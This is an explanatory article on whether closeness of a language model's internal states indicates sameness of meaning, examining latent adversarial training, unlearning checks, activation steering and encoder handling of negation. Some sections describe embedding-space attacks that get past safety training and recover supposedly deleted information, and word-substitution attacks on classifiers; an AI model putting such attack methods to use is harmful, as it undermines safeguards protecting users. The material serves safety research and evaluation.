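# When Distance in a Model's Internal Representation Is a Sound Proxy for Sameness of Meaning

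## What does it mean to use distance inside a model as a stand-in for meaning?

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. To get from the text to the probabilities, the model uses vectors, long lists of numbers that one can picture as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Several methods in AI safety depend on some version of the assumption that two texts mean much the same thing if their points are close together, and different things if their points are far apart. Developers rely on this assumption when they train a model to resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet, or check whether it has forgotten dangerous knowledge. Researchers also rely on it when they attack a model through its internal numbers, or edit those numbers to change its behaviour. These methods use distance as a proxy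 because a computer can measure it quickly, while nobody knows how to measure meaning.

### From text to internal states

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the token's embedding. (Confusingly, "embedding" is also the usual name for the single vector that a separate program, an encoder, produces for a whole text.) The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the case of GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vectors that come in; each adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding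 AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as two additions:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the vectors at all token positions after layer ℓ, and h₀ for the embeddings at the start. The vectors at any depth are therefore the embeddings plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, or a hidden or internal state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model this way and advises against the common practice of calling the later vectors "embeddings" too, because the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens. For example, the word "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but a few layers later its activation can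 differ because attention has brought in information from the preceding word.

In models of this kind, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the state at the last position can reflect the whole text. People often compare two texts by comparing their states at that position. A final step turns the last layer's vector there into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

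Two different texts with the same meaning almost never produce exactly the same state in a model, so only the closeness of their states could indicate that they mean the same thing. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for a transformer with smooth components and random starting parameters, two different prompts lead to different last-token states with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. This holds even if the prompts differ only by a comma. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that produced the same state.

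### Two ways to measure closeness

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. For two-dimensional vectors a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂) it is

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²).

Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction. It divides the dot product of the vectors by the product of their lengths,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

and runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. With more dimensions the sums simply get longer. Take a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), whose lengths are 5, 10 and 5:

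| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (18 + 32) / 50 = 1 |
| a and c | √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 |
| b and c | √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.39 | (24 + 24) / 50 = 0.96 |

The nearest neighbour of a is c by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but b by cosine similarity, because b points in exactly the same direction as a and differs only in length. Even in two dimensions, then, what counts as "close" depends on the measure chosen, and no measure is privileged. Most of the methods below use Euclidean distance or a related measure, and work with a perturbation ball, which is the set of all states within a fixed distance ε of a given state.

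### Three tests of "same meaning"

Sameness of meaning is no more settled a notion than distance. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of text search, describes semantic similarity as "an ill-defined notion that is highly context dependent". An argument that relies on sameness of meaning therefore needs a working test for it, and at least three are available.

Under the entailment test, two texts mean the same thing if competent readers judge that each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. *Propaganda AI* (2025) formally defines equivalence between a model's answers this way, with a small language model replacing the reader. The test is stricter than the everyday notion of paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus of sentence pairs in which annotators found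 entailment in both directions for only 64% of the pairs they had judged to be paraphrases, in one direction for 28%, and in neither for 8%.

Under the response test, two prompts count as the same if the same response is right for both, even if they say different things. This is the coarsest of the tests, and much safety training requires no finer one. For example, requests for help with forging a passport and with poisoning a well do not entail each other, but they count as the same under this test because a refusal is right for both.

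Under the output test, two prompts mean the same to a given model if the model produces the same distribution of outputs for both, without reference to readers or right answers. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea by representing a prompt as the scores the model gives to every possible continuation, including whole passages. The next token alone provides too little information, since a word like "The" is often the most likely continuation whatever the prompt is about. To compare two prompts, the method samples continuations from each, scores every sample under both prompts, and averages the differences in log-likelihood per token. Sampling 10 to 20 continuations per prompt is enough for a usable estimate.

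However, the output test must allow small differences, because if it required exact equality, no two different texts would count as having the same meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues from internal states to outputs, showing that different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities too.

The tests can agree. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) makes a theoretical case that entailment could be recoverable from text probabilities alone, if those probabilities reflect the goals people have when they write. Actual models are another matter, as one pair of sentences is enough to show. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people, and compare two descriptions of a response programme:

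- "200 people are saved for certain."
- "400 people will die for certain."

The pair passes the entailment test, because a reader who knows the background and takes 200 to mean exactly 200 can infer either sentence from the other. It also passes the response test, because whether the programme is better than some alternative cannot depend on which description one saw. But it fails the output test. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) offered models a choice between a safe option of this sort and a gamble that would save everything or nothing, on four topics, each worded once as gains and once as losses. With no further information available, all six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1 chose it in every run under the gain wording and in 38% of runs under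 the loss wording.

These were models from 2024 and 2025 that answered directly, and the failure was due more to the models than to the sentences. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models in which conversational models were sensitive to such wording, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were not. So two sentences can mean the same to one model and not to another. The effect also occurs in problems that aren't about gains and losses. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two wordings of the same voting dilemma. The cooperative option received 4.3% of answers when the wording was about individual survival and 68.8% when it was about everyone's survival. These two wordings are a little less closely matched, since one doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie, but that can hardly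 explain a gap of 64 points.

### Soundness and completeness

"Close means same" and "same means close" are different claims, and people who use the proxy often slide from one to the other. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, point out the slide: models learn to map similar expressions to nearby points, and in practice people assume the reverse as well. Two terms borrowed from logic keep the claims apart. Fix a test of sameness, a measure of distance d and a threshold ε. Then for any two texts s and t:

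- The proxy is **sound** if, whenever d(s, t) ≤ ε, the texts mean the same.
- The proxy is **complete** if, whenever the texts mean the same, d(s, t) ≤ ε. Put the other way round, texts further apart than ε differ in meaning.

A soundness error occurs when two states are close but differ in meaning. If "take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" lay within ε of each other, anyone who trusted the proxy would treat a dangerous instruction as harmless. A completeness error occurs when two states are far apart but have the same meaning. If a request in English lay far from its Finnish translation, the same person would treat them as different requests. They might then assume that testing a safeguard on one showed nothing about the other, or that a model that had lost its representation of one had lost the knowledge behind both. How often real texts produce either error has to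 be measured. A larger ε allows more soundness errors but reduces completeness errors.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem earlier for image recognition in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They treated the label people would give an image as the truth, which amounts to the response test. They called a distance aligned with the truth if every image that shares a label with a given image is closer to it than any image with a different label. With an aligned distance, one could set a threshold around each image that makes neither kind of error. Constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

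Tramèr and colleagues showed how a guarantee can fail to protect meaning when the distance it uses is not aligned with human judgement. They studied a model for recognising handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to give the correct answer and to keep that answer under any change within a set distance. By hand, they made changes within that distance that led human judges to see a different digit. The model agreed with the judges on 12% of the altered images. Its original answer stayed the same, as guaranteed, but was usually wrong for the altered image, because the ball around the original image was not sound and included images of other digits.

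### Four uses of the proxy

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) fine-tunes a model while an optimiser disturbs its activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at a chosen layer into a lower part f and an upper part g. For each training input xᵢ with target response yᵢ, the optimiser looks for the shift δᵢ, of length at most ε, that makes the model do worst, and training then adjusts the parameters θ to do better there:

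min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The target yᵢ is the same for every shift within the ball. The developers do not expect an attacker to change the model's internal states directly. They hope that failures that are hard to find by searching through texts, such as jailbreaks or hidden triggers planted in training, are easier to find among internal states. Casper and colleagues note that no actual text produces some of these states when the model runs normally, and they count this as part of the method's appeal. However, they clip the disturbed activations to the range found in the current batch to reduce the risk of reaching an irrelevant region.

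In *embedding-space attacks*, the attacker is not restricted to real tokens and optimises the input vectors directly until the model produces the unwanted behaviour. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that this gets past safety training more efficiently than searching for words, and also used it to extract supposedly deleted information. They present it as a threat to models whose weights anyone can download, and for that purpose the vectors need not correspond to any text. Distance is used as a proxy for meaning when someone takes the attack's success as evidence of what a user could obtain by typing.

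Evaluations of unlearning test whether a model has lost the knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that test scores can mislead, because brief further training often brings the "forgotten" material back. They instead measure how far the model's representations have moved. One of their measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. Studies differ in which model they use for comparison. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) expects successful unlearning to leave an image model closer, by CKA, to one retrained without the data than to the original. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Here the distance is between two models given the same input, and it is a stand-in for sameness of knowledge rather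 than sameness of meaning.

*Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change one trait of its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes a common recipe, in which the researcher averages the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, and subtracts one average from the other. The researcher then multiplies the resulting vector by a chosen strength and adds it at every token position. Many researchers treat the steered model as the same model facing the same prompt, with only its willingness to refuse changed.

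| Use | Inference it needs | What that asks of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | The target response stays right for every state in the ball, and the dangerous variants of the prompt lie inside it | Soundness for the first part and completeness for the second, both by the response test |
| Embedding-space attack, as evidence about prompts | The attacked state stands for some text that would draw the same behaviour | Soundness by the output test, with a real text close enough to the attacked state |
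| Evaluation of unlearning | Changed representations mean lost knowledge | Completeness: far apart means different |
| Activation steering | Everything except the target trait stays as it was | Soundness in every respect but one, over the distance that the steering vector covers |

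## Do texts that mean the same lie close together inside a model?

Paraphrases usually lie closer together than texts about different things. It is much less certain that they lie closer together than contradictory texts about the same thing. The evidence comes from two kinds of model. Generative language models, such as those behind chatbots, learn to predict the next token, and any match between distance and meaning in their hidden states is a by-product. Text encoders, which search systems use to match queries with documents, learn from examples to give similar texts similar vectors. Latent adversarial training and activation steering depend on the hidden states of generative models, but much of the research on negation has used encoders.

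### Paraphrases in generative models

The most direct evidence in favour of the proxy comes from a method for correcting facts in a model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, store a small correction for each question, along with the hidden state that the question produces at a middle layer. When a new question arrives, their system, RILKE, applies the correction whose stored state is nearest. This can only work if a reworded question lands near the original. For a question x, a paraphrase x̂ and an unrelated question x′, they expected

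‖h(x̂) − h(x)‖ < ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖,

where h is the state at the last token.

Paraphrases also share words, which alone could explain such a result. Liu and colleagues therefore paired each question with a rival, the non-paraphrase in their dataset that overlapped with it most in wording. For a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in the fashion industry, the paraphrase scored 0.35 on a standard measure of word overlap, while the rival, about William Watson's achievements in medicine, scored 0.60. Yet the paraphrase was closer in hidden space, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (an angle of about 11 degrees) against 0.93 (about 22 degrees) for the rival. Across the dataset, the rivals shared more wording with the originals than the paraphrases did (0.61 against 0.51 on average), but the paraphrases were clearly closer in Euclidean distance.

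This result shows which texts lie closer together, but not how close two texts must be to count as having the same meaning. RILKE applies a correction only if the question's similarity to the nearest stored state is at least 0.9. The question about William Watson has a similarity of 0.93 to the one about Bae Geu-rin, so RILKE would apply the Bae Geu-rin correction if it held no closer one. In practice, the threshold excluded more than 98% of 5,000 unrelated exam questions, and more than 93% of paraphrases were matched to the right one of 306 groups of corrections. But in a test with 15,000 short facts from another dataset, the nearest state belonged to the right fact only 51% of the time. A dedicated retrieval system was right 48% of the time, so the task itself was hard, probably in part because so many facts were crowded together.

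Single words caused some of the errors. In one completeness error, a question asked for Žarko Petan's occupation "based on the evidence provided". A rewording that asked what the evidence suggested about his profession ended up in a group of questions about evidence, and the model answered it incorrectly.

Liu and colleagues also tested a perturbation ball. They assumed that paraphrases fall within a small distance of the original state, and trained each correction to keep working when random noise shifted that state. Raising the noise setting from 0 to 0.05, which enlarged the ball, increased the score for answers to paraphrases from 0.865 to 0.921. The score for the original questions fell from 1.000 to 0.995, probably because neighbouring corrections began to interfere with each other. But the competing questions were mostly about other people, and the study did not test whether a statement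 lies far from its denial.

Another test of the proxy compares a model's internal distances with its behaviour. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight generative models two word-association tests that psychologists use on people, with 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice test, the model was given a noun and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association test, it produced five words of its own. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar patterns of answers. The researchers compared these similarities with the cosine similarities between the models' hidden states for the same nouns. They first subtracted the average state, because a few directions common to all states can otherwise dominate the cosine.

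Averaged over models and layers, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the free-association test, where answers range over so many words that two nouns seldom share any, which makes the similarities noisy. The agreement was weaker among close neighbours. Of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in hidden space, only about one in five was also among its five nearest by forced choice. About half were also among its five nearest in the combined hidden states of the other models, so randomness in the hidden states doesn't explain the low figure. Single nouns are very different from whole prompts, but perturbation balls concern near neighbours, where hidden states and behaviour agreed least.

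### Which layer

Program code allows a cleaner test than ordinary language, because the rules of a programming language determine whether two programs do the same thing. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, changed only the spacing or naming style of programs, for instance turning "sortedLst" into "sorted_lst". Such edits don't affect what a program does, but they change how its text is split into tokens. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a generative model for code, they compared the hidden state at the end of each edited stretch before and after the edit. The cosine similarity was almost 0 for the input embeddings. It rose in the middle layers, where it levelled off for most edits, and fell at the last layer.

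Two spacing edits kept the similarity low even in the middle layers. One put a space inside an empty pair of brackets, and the other put a space between a closing bracket and the full stop after it. Both spaced forms are about a thousand times rarer on GitHub than the usual ones. The first edit was also among those that most often flipped the answers of the nine models in the study between right and wrong. The original and edited programs do the same thing, and the same response is right for both, but the models did not treat them alike. Whether the large distance was an error therefore depends on the test of sameness. It is useful for predicting a model's behaviour but misleading as a guide to what a program does.

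The best layer depends on the purpose. In the word-association study, hidden states matched forced choices most closely about 30% of the way through the network when the researchers used a short prompt about the noun itself. When they averaged a noun's states over 50 ordinary sentences, the match was closest at about 72%. RILKE's corrections carried over to paraphrases best near the middle of the network.

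The fall at the last layer makes sense because the model computes next-token probabilities directly from that layer's states, so training favours states that make the right token easy to predict. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The 2024 Olympics took place in" should both be followed by "Paris", so training can push their final states together even though the texts say different things. It can also push paraphrases apart if their next words differ.

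Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied how far this can go. A long stretch of text hardly ever occurs twice in training data, so nearly every context comes with exactly one correct next token. For that situation, with K equally common next tokens, a theory known as neural collapse predicts the final arrangement. All contexts with the same next token end up at the same point, and any two of the K points have a cosine similarity of

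−1/(K − 1).

With eight possible tokens, that is about −0.14 for every pair. Distance would then show only whether two contexts share a next token.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages whose hidden structure they knew. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs described a colour and a shape, and the model had to produce one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. After 30 passes through the data, the last-layer states reflected shared attributes, so a red circle was closer to a red square than to a blue star. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, especially in the larger models, and the states mostly grouped by label. The shift was less complete in two more complex languages. Grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, while traces of shared attributes could remain in earlier and intermediate layers.

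Zhao and colleagues leave open how much of this applies to large language models, which don't make thousands of passes over the same text. They describe a mechanism that can make last-layer distance a less reliable measure of similarity in meaning, but they don't predict how large the effect is in any particular model. The pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder is consistent with this mechanism, but also with other explanations.

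### Negation in text encoders

Even encoders, which developers train for similarity, often place a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took two headlines that human raters had judged almost equivalent (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1), "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.82, but gave the first headline and its negation 0.94. Of the nine encoders Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally.

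Most close paraphrases do better than this one. Cao ran eight encoders on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and compared the first sentence of each pair with its partner and with its own negation. When raters had scored the partner between 0.8 and 1, the partner was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. When they had scored it between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time, and for partners on largely unrelated topics it was closer 99% of the time. The encoders therefore place a negation about as close to the original as a sentence that people rate as roughly equivalent but different in some important detail.

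An encoder that places a sentence near its negation can be defended, because it fits the raters' scale quite well. That scale runs from "different topics" at the bottom to "completely equivalent" at the top, and sentences that share a topic score above the bottom even when they disagree. Such an encoder would even be useful to someone searching for documents on polar bears and obesity. It is a mistake, though, to take the closeness as evidence that two texts mean the same.

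Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured which changes of meaning encoders miss. Their software turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph, and generates a new sentence from the result. A separate model then discarded every new sentence unless it was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. When two people checked 200 of the remaining pairs, they found a change of meaning in at least 98% of them. The researchers counted an encoder as fooled if it placed the original at least as close to the altered sentence as to a true paraphrase. Across 29 encoders the rates were as follows:

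| Edit | Example | Encoder fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | a big snake → a small snake | 30.96% |
| Negate | you need → you don't need | 29.17% |
| Swap roles | the snake bites the tiger → the tiger bites the snake | 20.84% |
| Remove a detail | the snake bites the tiger → the snake bites | 10.33% |
| Use a more general word (a hypernym) | snake → animal | 8.69% |

The figure for more general words, 9%, is surprisingly low, and the filter is a likelier reason than the one Li and colleagues suggest, that the change is subtle. A subtle change should leave the altered sentence closer to the original and so cause more encoder errors. A sentence about a snake normally entails the same sentence about an animal, so most such edits produce no contradiction and the filter removes them. Those that passed must have changed the meaning more drastically, so the 9% is a poor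 guide to ordinary edits of this kind.

Encoders also fail more often when the paraphrase uses different words from the original. Li and colleagues used one collection in which paraphrases reuse nearly all the same words, and another, written by ChatGPT, in which they use mostly different ones. On the first, most of the encoders scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy. On the second, the best scored 0.80 and the worst 0.34. So a "not" does change an encoder's output, but in many encoders it changes it less than a change of vocabulary does. Of the 29 encoders in the study, the one that ranked highest on a popular general benchmark came about twentieth on this test.

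### Why opposites end up close, and how far training helps

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trace the problem to the way models learn words. Most methods rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning. This works well for telling "soup" from "bicycle", but "hot" and "cold" appear in nearly the same contexts. For example, either can follow "the soup is too". A model that learns from contexts therefore gets nearly the same evidence about both words and gives them similar vectors.

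With a sentence and its negation, arithmetic adds to the problem. Many encoders represent a sentence by the average of its token vectors. If a sentence of n tokens has the average m, then adding one token with vector v moves the average by

(v − m) / (n + 1).

Inserting "not" into a ten-token sentence moves the average of its token vectors only one eleventh of the way towards the vector for "not". In a real encoder, attention also passes the negation on to the other tokens and shifts their vectors, but the average still need not move far. A paraphrase may replace half the words, so it can move the average further than the negation does.

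Truong and colleagues tried to repair this by further training. They had GPT-3.5 write four negations and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. For "I will go to school", a hedged version might be "I will probably go to school" and a negation "I will not go to school". They then trained an encoder called MPNet to pull each sentence q towards a hedged version p⁺ and away from negations p⁻, by minimising

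−log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity. The loss falls as the hedged version gets closer or the negations get further away.

The training changed some similarity scores a lot. Before it, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 to a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. Afterwards the figures were 0.39 and 0.85. The average score on four tests of negation rose from 32 to 54. In one of them, a model must match two contrasting queries with the right documents. The original encoder scored 8% on this test, where guessing would give 25%, so its errors were systematic. The retrained encoder did much better, at 41%, but was still wrong more often than right.

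The repair lowered the average score over 56 general tasks only from 58.8 to 57.1, but scores fell more in searching for documents (43 to 36) and in grouping texts by topic (44 to 37). Both tasks benefit from keeping a sentence near its negation. The new distances also reflect the researchers' decision to treat a sentence with "probably" as close to the same sentence without it, although "I will probably go" and "I will go" are not equivalent under the entailment test.

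Cao left the encoder unchanged and reweighted the coordinates of its vectors. Cao calculated how much each coordinate helped, on average, to make paraphrases score higher than negations, then gave the helpful coordinates more weight in the cosine. On a harder test that combines negation with opposites, where guessing gives 33%, eight encoders averaged 59% before the change and 74% after it, with only 200 examples used to set the weights. The vectors therefore already contained a good deal of information about negation, but plain cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

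Nastase and Merlo found a similar mismatch between distance and content in four models of the BERT family, which are older encoders that learn mainly by filling in or checking words. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special summary token, and the vector of one randomly chosen token. In RoBERTa, all three vectors lay close together but performed very differently on 216 language tasks. In Electra and DeBERTa, the average and summary vectors were almost at right angles but performed about equally well. For Electra, a system trained to detect phrase structure from one kind of vector also worked on the others, so the vectors seem to encode that information in the same form despite the distance between them. Two vectors can therefore be far apart and still carry much the same usable information, or be close together and differ in it. The study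 compared different vectors for the same sentence, so it gives no error rate for pairs of texts.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the hidden states of generative models. Cao also tested three encoders built from generative models. Before reweighting, they scored 55%, 59% and 82% on the harder negation test, so building an encoder from a generative model doesn't guarantee that it handles negation well. However, all three had been trained further for similarity. An ordinary generative model needs to track negation to predict well, because different words are likely to follow "The soup was not hot, so she" and "The soup was hot, so she". But later layers only need to be able to detect the difference, and they can do that even when the two sentences' representations are close together. None of the studies of generative models described here compared a sentence with its negation. The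 RILKE study changed the subject of the question, the word-association study used single nouns, and *TOKDRIFT* changed only the form of the code.

### When someone searches for the errors

In 2020, researchers who attack text classifiers encountered the weakness of similarity thresholds. A typical attack replaced words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changed its answer, for example from labeling a film review positive to labeling it negative. The attack only counts if the text still means the same, and nobody could read every altered text, so the attackers compared vectors instead. They accepted a replacement if the new word's vector was close enough to the old one's, and some also required the vectors of the whole sentences to be similar.

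Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to judge the output of two leading attacks of this kind. The alterations often changed the meaning of the text, and 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. The researchers had to raise the similarity thresholds considerably to satisfy the judges. With stricter limits on both meaning and grammar, the attack success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points. Stricter limits also reject some genuine paraphrases, so the drop is not a count of soundness errors. Still, loose thresholds accounted for much of the classifiers' apparent weakness.

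In a second paper from the same year, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris pointed out that such an attack involves two models, and either may be at fault. If the meaning really has changed, the classifier's new answer may be correct, and the similarity model was wrong to accept the text. Morris called these cases second-order adversarial examples and looked for them by attacking two similarity measures directly. Both measures had them, though they were typically less common than ordinary adversarial examples. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares whole-sentence vectors, worked reasonably well as a check on meaning, but BERTScore, which matches the token vectors of the two texts, was nearly useless.

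Both measures are now old, but the problem does not depend on them. Cao's 77% and the error rates in *Sentence Smith* describe texts that nobody chose for their effect on a particular encoder. An attacker, or an optimiser in a training loop, tries many candidates and keeps those that pass the similarity check and change the model's output. Texts whose meaning has changed are well suited to doing both, so the search tends to collect cases in which the proxy is wrong, and the error rate among its results can be far higher than in ordinary text.

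## Which measure of distance should count?

Cao's reweighting corrected some of the proxy's errors by changing only the measure of distance. Training does not determine which measure is correct, so researchers have to choose one, and each choice so far has solved some problems but left others unsolved.

### The same outputs with different distances

The final step of a language model multiplies the last state, h, by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product Uh contains one score per token, called a logit, and a fixed formula (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix A, and replace h by Ah and U by UA⁻¹. Since

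(UA⁻¹)(Ah) = Uh,

every logit stays the same, and so does every probability. The distances can change a great deal, however. Let A = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, and consider three states:

| State before | State after | Distance from first state before | Distance from first state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0) | (11, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
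| (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0.1 |

The nearest neighbour of the first state was (1.1, 0), but after the change it is the state that used to be (1, 1) and is now (10, 0.1). The outputs stay the same. For example, a token whose row in U is (2, 3) gives (1, 1) a logit of 2 + 3 = 5. After the change, its row is (0.2, 30), and the logit for (10, 0.1) is still 2 + 3 = 5. Cosine similarity changes too, since the angle between the first and third states falls from 45 degrees to about 0.6 degrees.

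Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has no reason to prefer one version to the other. One could even carry out the change in many real transformers. Just before U, they multiply each coordinate of the state by a learned number. Multiplying the first of these numbers by 10, dividing the second by 10 and adjusting U to match would give a model that no user could tell from the original. (Some models also use U as their table of input embeddings, and these would need a separate copy.)

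This freedom is complete only at the last layer. In earlier layers, many components read the same residual stream, and a typical transformer rescales the stream by its overall size before each reading. Stretching a single direction changes that size by an amount that depends on the text, and no fixed adjustment of the weights can undo this. In the simplest designs, the whole stream can still be rotated, or enlarged by a single factor that the rescaling then removes. Neither change affects which states are nearest neighbours, but enlarging the stream changes every distance. If one model's stream is twice as large as another's, a ball of radius 0.5 covers different texts in the two models, even if they behave identically.

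Attention components allow still more freedom. Attention compares two vectors, a query and a key, by their dot product, so stretching all the keys in one direction and shrinking the queries to match doesn't change the result. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses the cosine similarity between stored keys to decide which ones to discard. Two versions of a model that compute the same function can therefore lose different tokens under KeyDiff, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The usual way of encoding word order in queries and keys reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

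### Which representations count as the same?

Yao and colleagues argue that any claim about representations should state which changes count as mere changes of description. A claim about the model's function must then hold after every such change, including those that the architecture allows. They sort common quantities by what they survive:

| Changes that count as mere redescription | Quantities that stay the same |
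|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting, shifting | Distances and lengths |
| The same, plus enlarging everything by one factor | Angles between directions, nearest neighbours, CKA in its linear form |
| Any invertible linear map, plus shifting | Rank, and how well a linear map can relate two sets of states |

A perturbation ball needs the strictest row of the table, because its radius is an absolute distance. If scaling up the whole residual stream counts as describing the same model differently, then "within 0.5" isn't a fact about what the model computes. "Closer than the typical paraphrase" could still be one, because scaling doesn't change which of two distances is larger.

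One might object that training returns one particular set of parameters, so the distances in that model are facts about it whatever other versions are possible. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that a researcher who wants to generalize must show that the distances are stable across training runs. The objection has some force for latent adversarial training and steering, which work on one model at a time. Developers can measure how well distance follows meaning in the model they have. But they can't assume that a value of ε that worked in one model, or at one layer, covers the same range of meanings in another.

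### An attempt to build meaning into the measure

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity both come from the ordinary dot product, which is one of many possible inner products. Park and colleagues proposed using a causal inner product, in which the directions for any two causally separable concepts are at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both.

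Nobody could list enough concepts to find such an inner product directly. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, information about one concept reveals almost nothing about a separable one. For example, learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of candidates, of which they use the simplest:

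⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′.

Here γ and γ′ are directions among the rows of U, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of those rows over the vocabulary. The choice is not unique, because d numbers remain free in a space of d dimensions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting them.

The matching distance between two states h and h′ is

√( (h − h′)ᵀ Cov(γ) (h − h′) ).

This is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the change in logits between the two states. It does not depend on A. If the coordinates of U's rows in the example above are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the distances from the first state are 0.1 and 1 before the change of coordinates. Afterwards the variances are 0.01 and 100, which exactly offsets the rescaling of the states, so the distances stay the same. The measure therefore solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates at the last layer.

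Whether it captures meaning is more doubtful. Park and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2 the directions for separable concepts were close to right angles under the new inner product. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this would happen even with random directions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma-2B, the model they used, n is 2,048 and the standard deviation is about 0.02, so almost any two directions are nearly at right angles.

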